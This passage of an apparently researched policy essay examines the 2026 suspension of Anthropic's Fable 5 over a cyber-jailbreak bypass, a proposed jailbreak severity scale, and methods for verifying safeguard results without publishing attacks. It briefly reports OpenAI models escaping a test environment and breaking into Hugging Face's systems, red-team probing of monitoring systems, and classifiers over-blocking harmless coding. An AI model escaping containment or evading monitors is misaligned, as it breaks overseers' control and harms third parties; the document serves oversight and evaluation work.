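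Both sides could be right about what happened and still disagree about the risk. Even if weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon did, someone who used Amazon's method on harder targets might have got help that no weaker model could give. Officials seem to have reasoned this way, since one told Axios that other models posed no such threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set.

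Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws from Amazon's report. A stronger test would use flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, and count how many Fable 5 finds with the bypass. Anthropic has the models to run this test and could publish the rate without describing the bypass.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* observed that Anthropic was in an awkward position because, after months of stressing how dangerous these models were, it had to argue that older ones could do the same things. The two claims are compatible, since a powerful model can also give ordinary help. But a company that has advertised its models as exceptionally dangerous will find it hard to persuade a worried official that a particular bypass is harmless.

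### What the fix cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but with too little detail to help an attacker. The company doesn't give the number of trials or a separate result for variants of the technique.

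Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. At launch, it had said that the safeguards diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Without a comparable figure for July, customers couldn't tell whether the fix had raised the rate slightly or doubled it.

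Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. The 99% figure, if accurate, is evidence against her first prediction, at least for this one technique. Her second prediction is better supported. She has also complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Some of the harm to defensive work was temporary, since Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5.

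Claims about the fix became stronger as other people repeated them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were strong. If CAISI had published even a one-page summary, readers could have seen which account was correct.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

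During the suspension, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. In early July Anthropic published a draft, developed with its Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 means that the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert must sort through to find the parts that work scores lower.
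- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the scores:

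Total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

The total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

An assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include an exceptionally dangerous output, no fix likely soon, or a jailbreak that is worse in combination with another. In one example from *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. In another, help with a basic database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

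Publishing a jailbreak method can raise its severity level even though the jailbreak itself does exactly what it did before. While a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential, it scores 0 for discoverability, so its total is the sum of its first three scores. Publication raises the discoverability score to its maximum. If the added points bring the total into the next band, the level rises, so a jailbreak near the top of the medium band becomes high or worse. Publication doesn't change the level if capability gain is zero, or if the method was already easy enough to find to have the maximum discoverability score.

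Something like this happened with Amazon's technique. On 11 June it was known mainly to companies and officials. By 15 June the press was describing it, mainly because the suspension had made it news. If the technique's capability gain was above zero, the government's attempt to contain the jailbreak may have raised its rating.

Anthropic's own example shows how a jailbreak's rating for capability gain can fall over time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. If a model had existed then and someone had jailbroken it into finding Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A present-day model jailbroken into giving the same answer scores zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

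A CJS rating therefore needs a date. It also depends on what other companies do. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do, so the jailbreak's rating falls even if Anthropic has fixed nothing. This is reasonable for a measure of added harm, but it means that a falling rating is poor evidence that a safeguard has improved.

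### A developer drafting its own test

The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably score CJS-0 on this scale, if one accepts Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had based its defence on the one axis that can end the scoring by itself. Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies it evaluates will face the same doubts as software vendors who score their own flaws.

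The criterion has independent support, however. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, appeared four days before Anthropic first outlined its scale. It proposes four axes, one of which, "unlocks", also places already available abilities at the low end. The others are universality, depth (whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a long conversation or a long autonomous task) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). Diffusion usefully distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a working prompt.

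The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring. They would receive the reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and decide what to make public. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but it would leave the decision with a government that was a party to the Fable dispute.

Anthropic's floor rule restrains developers less than it appears to, because a developer that can't lower the final level can still choose the scores that produce it. The choice of comparison models may decide whether capability gain is zero. Outsiders could check each rating more easily if it came with its four scores, the comparison models and those models' success rates.

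Developers can also keep a jailbreak's discoverability score lower by binding their testers to nondisclosure agreements. A researcher who later publishes the method will then seem to have caused the higher rating. Developers could avoid this by giving each jailbreak two ratings, one for the present and one for once its method is public.

Software security rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 on a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model. Resilient Cyber points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS to set federal repair deadlines, partly because a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the flaw exposes. A jailbreak score has the same limitation, because one technique could do little harm through a customer-service chatbot and a great deal through an agent with access to a company's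 live systems.

Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral home for the scale, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so developers would have less influence over the scale but would still have some. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style scale in November, covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The forum is an industry body, so its proposal doesn't answer the objection either.

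### Would silence have been safer?

The suspension gives developers a reason to keep quiet about bypasses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. If a company thinks each disclosure carries even a 2% chance of an 18-day suspension, its expected loss is nearly nine hours of sales per disclosure.

Withholding test results would not have prevented Fable 5's suspension, because outsiders found the bypass. Anthropic had also disclosed at launch that AISI had broken the safeguards for single questions within hours, arguably a more serious finding, but by every published account it was Amazon's private report that led to the order. Eight days after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with a card disclosing that AISI had found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing. The suspension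 evidently hadn't deterred OpenAI from reporting this, though OpenAI may have felt safer because officials had said that other models were not in Mythos's class.

A shared scale would probably have helped in June by focusing the argument on capability gain, which tests can measure. With published success rates for Fable 5 under the bypass and for weaker models on the same flaws, Amazon, Anthropic and the government would at least have been arguing about the same numbers. Sacks thought the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved".

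According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard no current model meets. If they considered any bypass unacceptable, a score for this one might not have prevented the suspension.

The two sides also distrusted each other. They were already fighting over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic had motivated the order. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Kahn cites an unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who said that choosing Moussouris as reviewer may have made the dispute worse because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". A severity score from a reviewer whom one side rejected would have settled nothing, so developers and governments would do well to agree on a reviewer before the next bypass is found.

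To improve relations, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test each new safeguard. These commitments may prevent another rushed order, but they mostly give officials more information in private. Customers who had lost the model for 18 days learned that the fix worked over 99% of the time, but they got no figure for how much more of their harmless work it would block.

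## Checking a result without publishing the attack

When Claude Fable 5 returned, the public had only Anthropic's account of what CAISI had concluded about its safeguards. Publishing Amazon's method would have let anyone check, but it would also have given criminals the attack. There are several ways for a publisher to let someone else check a result while keeping the attack secret.

| Method | What the checker sees | What the public learns | How it can fail |
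|---|---|---|---|
| Full version for selected readers | The unredacted report | The redacted report, and any comments from those readers | Readers leak it, keep quiet or never receive it |
| Controlled inspection | Stored transcripts and logs, on the owner's computers | The checker's verdict | The owner leaves records out |
| Repetition by a second tester | The attack and a copy of the system | A second result | The system has changed since the first test |
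| Cryptographic commitment | The secret record, once the tester releases it | That nobody has altered the record | The record was false or incomplete from the start |
| Assessors inside the company | Systems, staff and documents | Whatever the developer doesn't redact | The assessors grow too close to the company |

### A full version for selected readers

FAR.AI, MLCommons and Barton-Cooper all offer vetted readers material that they don't publish. The public benefits most when those readers can tell the public whether the missing material matters. In the best recent example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The example concerns the speed of Anthropic's research, not its safeguards.

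The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement matched the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two. Similarly, a system card could report "no universal jailbreak" without disclosing that an attack got the model to answer seven questions out of eight.

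A reviewer can also tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacked most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic had removed because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

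A developer may withhold the full version of a report even from a parliament. The chair of the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. In Anthropic's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused for commercial reasons to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. A developer asked for a working jailbreak would also have a safety reason to refuse, so a committee could expect the same answer.

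Sharing the full version more widely makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking an attack, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will. Attackers also target checkers: METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. METR (2026) also describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

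### Inspection on the owner's computers

A publisher can let a checker inspect the evidence where it is held instead of handing out copies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in patent cases, where reviewers read secret source code on the owner's secured computers, take no copies away and have each inspection logged. Researchers who use sensitive health data work under similar rules. Someone inspecting a jailbreak test could read the transcripts, confirm which version of the model and safeguards produced them, score a sample of them and take away only the counts.

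The number of transcripts the inspector needs to read depends on the claim. Suppose a developer reports no bypasses in 1,000 attempts, but its judge model missed five. An inspector who reads 50 transcripts at random has about a 23% chance of seeing any of the five, and would need to read about 450 to have a 95% chance. The inspector can work more quickly by starting with the transcripts that the judge scored as nearly successful, then reading a random sample of the rest in case the judge missed something obvious.

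The inspector can only read the transcripts the developer kept. If the developer deleted those from a bad week of testing, the rest could all be genuine and the published rate still wrong. Server or billing logs would help because they show how many attempts the testers made. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a developer can undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluator's access, notes or records too tightly.

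### Running the attack again

An inspector can confirm that the records support a published rate. To find out whether the attack works, a second tester needs the attack, the marking rules and the same version of the model and its safeguards. Published results rarely include this much detail. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

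Only the developer of a hosted model can supply the right version, and it may fail to do so. AISI, for example, received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5's final safeguards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, warned that testers who examine a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it. In a safeguard test, that software includes the classifiers, so a rerun without them would test a different system.

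A second tester also needs to make enough attempts. Suppose the first tester reports a bypass rate of 30% and the second gets three successes in 20 tries, or 15%. If the true rate were 30%, the second tester would still get three or fewer successes about 11% of the time. Two testers who use the same judge model may also agree only because the judge makes the same mistakes for both.

Rerunning a known attack doesn't show how hard it was to find. To check a claim such as "seven hours of expert work", a second team with similar skill and access would have to search for an attack without seeing the first team's method. That would take far more work than a rerun, but it would provide the second timing that AISI's fortyfold figure lacks.

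### A fingerprint of the secret record

A tester may want to prove later that a record hasn't changed, without showing it to anyone now. Cryptographers call the solution a commitment. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The procedure has five steps:

1. The tester puts the whole record into one file: the prompts, the answers, the marks, the dates and the version of the model.
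2. The tester generates a long random key and stores it with the file.
3. The tester computes the fingerprint, C = H(k ‖ R), where H is the hash function, k the key, R the record, and ‖ means joining the two together.
4. The tester publishes C somewhere that fixes the date and that the tester can't edit, such as a public log.
5. Later, the tester gives R and k to a checker, who computes the fingerprint again. If it matches C, the record is the one the tester had on the day of publication.

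The random key prevents anyone from guessing the result from its fingerprint. If a tester fingerprinted only a bypass rate, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, anyone could quickly compute the fingerprints of all 1,001 possible values from 0% to 100% and find the match. A 256-bit key creates far too many combinations to try. A tester also can't practically prepare two different records with the same fingerprint, because a brute-force search for a matching pair would take about 2^128 attempts.

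A tester can also commit to many transcripts and reveal only one. The tester fingerprints each transcript with a separate key, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains. With 1,024 transcripts, the tester can prove that one belongs to the set by revealing that transcript, its key and ten other fingerprints. A developer could then examine the attack on its own model without seeing the attacks on its competitors' models.

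A published fingerprint would have been useful in the Fable dispute. Katie Moussouris got her copy of Amazon's report from Anthropic, one of the parties to the dispute. If Amazon had published a fingerprint of the report on 11 June, she and officials could have used it to check that their copies were unaltered, without Amazon having to reveal any of the text.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show how severe a bypass is. The record could describe a trivial one, so someone with the right expertise would still have to read it. The tester could also have invented the transcripts before computing the fingerprint. A developer could make this harder by digitally signing each answer along with the model version that gave it. An outside tester then couldn't forge a success, but the developer still could.

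A developer could also commit to the results of five bug bounties and later open only the best one. If it numbered the fingerprints and announced the total in advance, readers would know that four results were missing and could ask about them. A test that the developer never announced would still be hidden.

### Assessors with desks inside the company

Outside evaluators can check much more when they work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

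| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| What the developer can do | Require redactions in predefined categories, and decide what falls within them | Redact confidential information and request delays |

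OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that wants to keep its access may find the request hard to refuse. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let a developer redact material for reasons such as security or commercial sensitivity, but never merely because it is unfavourable. A working jailbreak is clearly security-sensitive, but a high bypass rate is both unfavourable and, arguably, helpful to attackers. Under the October terms, Anthropic would decide whether the rate was security-sensitive or merely unfavourable.

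METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed followed a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The work began in August, before Anthropic announced the October terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

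Two earlier projects show how much access matters. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several unknown weaknesses, including one it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another of the weaknesses within a day. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had six days on site, could not question the model involved, and used AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis.

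None of these projects measured how often outsiders get past the safeguards on a public model. Charnock and colleagues also focus on how developers use AI internally, although most of their advice about access and publication would apply to bypass rates too. SecureBio, whose work is closer to misuse, also evaluates Anthropic's models, but Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

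Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least quarterly. The developer would have narrow redaction rights, and the assessor would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body. As these assessments mature, Charnock and colleagues would also like the worst cases to go to a government body if the company fails to act.

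They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. This could persuade reluctant companies to take part. But if developers used the clause only after bad results, readers would soon treat a notice without findings as bad news, and the clause would protect developers less than they expected. Customers would still lack the details they needed to respond.

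Assessors who work with a developer for a long time may soften their findings because they have made friends there or hope for a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, imposing a waiting period before assessors can join a developer, and having colleagues outside the company review the findings. Rotation is difficult because each new person must learn complicated systems, and few people have the expertise. Funding can also make assessors dependent on developers. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by relying on donations, but it also uses access and free computing from the companies it evaluates.

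Assessors' reports, like test records, can create legal risk, so a company can end up worse off for agreeing to a voluntary assessment. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### What the law makes developers report

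Three US state laws and an EU code require some reporting on AI safety, but none requires developers to publish a bypass rate.

| | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Reports of serious incidents, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar documents, from January 2027 | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
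| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework that covers the use of outside assessors | An independent audit of compliance every year |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A full report on each model, with test results |

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably meet this duty by reporting that its safeguards had performed adequately. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state could penalise a developer for inventing a bypass rate, though not for omitting one.

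The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many jailbreaks. It includes expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The bypass that took Fable 5 offline, in which people asked for help with code, would probably fall outside the definition. A tester's jailbreak also doesn't count by itself as a "critical safety incident", which developers must normally report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

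SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The full version would help a later inspector, but it would contain only what the developer chose to write down.

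New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat their tests, which would have made the tests much easier to inspect and repeat. The governor and the legislature then agreed on a version that closely follows California's law, including its approach to redaction.

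Illinois goes further on outside checks. SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Developers must also describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess whether their protections work. But the audit tests whether a company has followed the rules, and the rules set no maximum bypass rate.

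The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a bypass rate. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a way to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter calls for protections that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. A signatory that had measured a relevant bypass rate would therefore have to give it to the AI Office, but the code doesn't prescribe the measurement.

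Five samples can't verify much, because if 5% of the transcripts in a test were marked wrongly, five chosen at random would all be marked correctly about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more. It receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public version may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

The newest US commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the timetable the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls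 are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards included a common way of measuring bypass rates, the auditors could check each company's figure without anyone publishing an attack.
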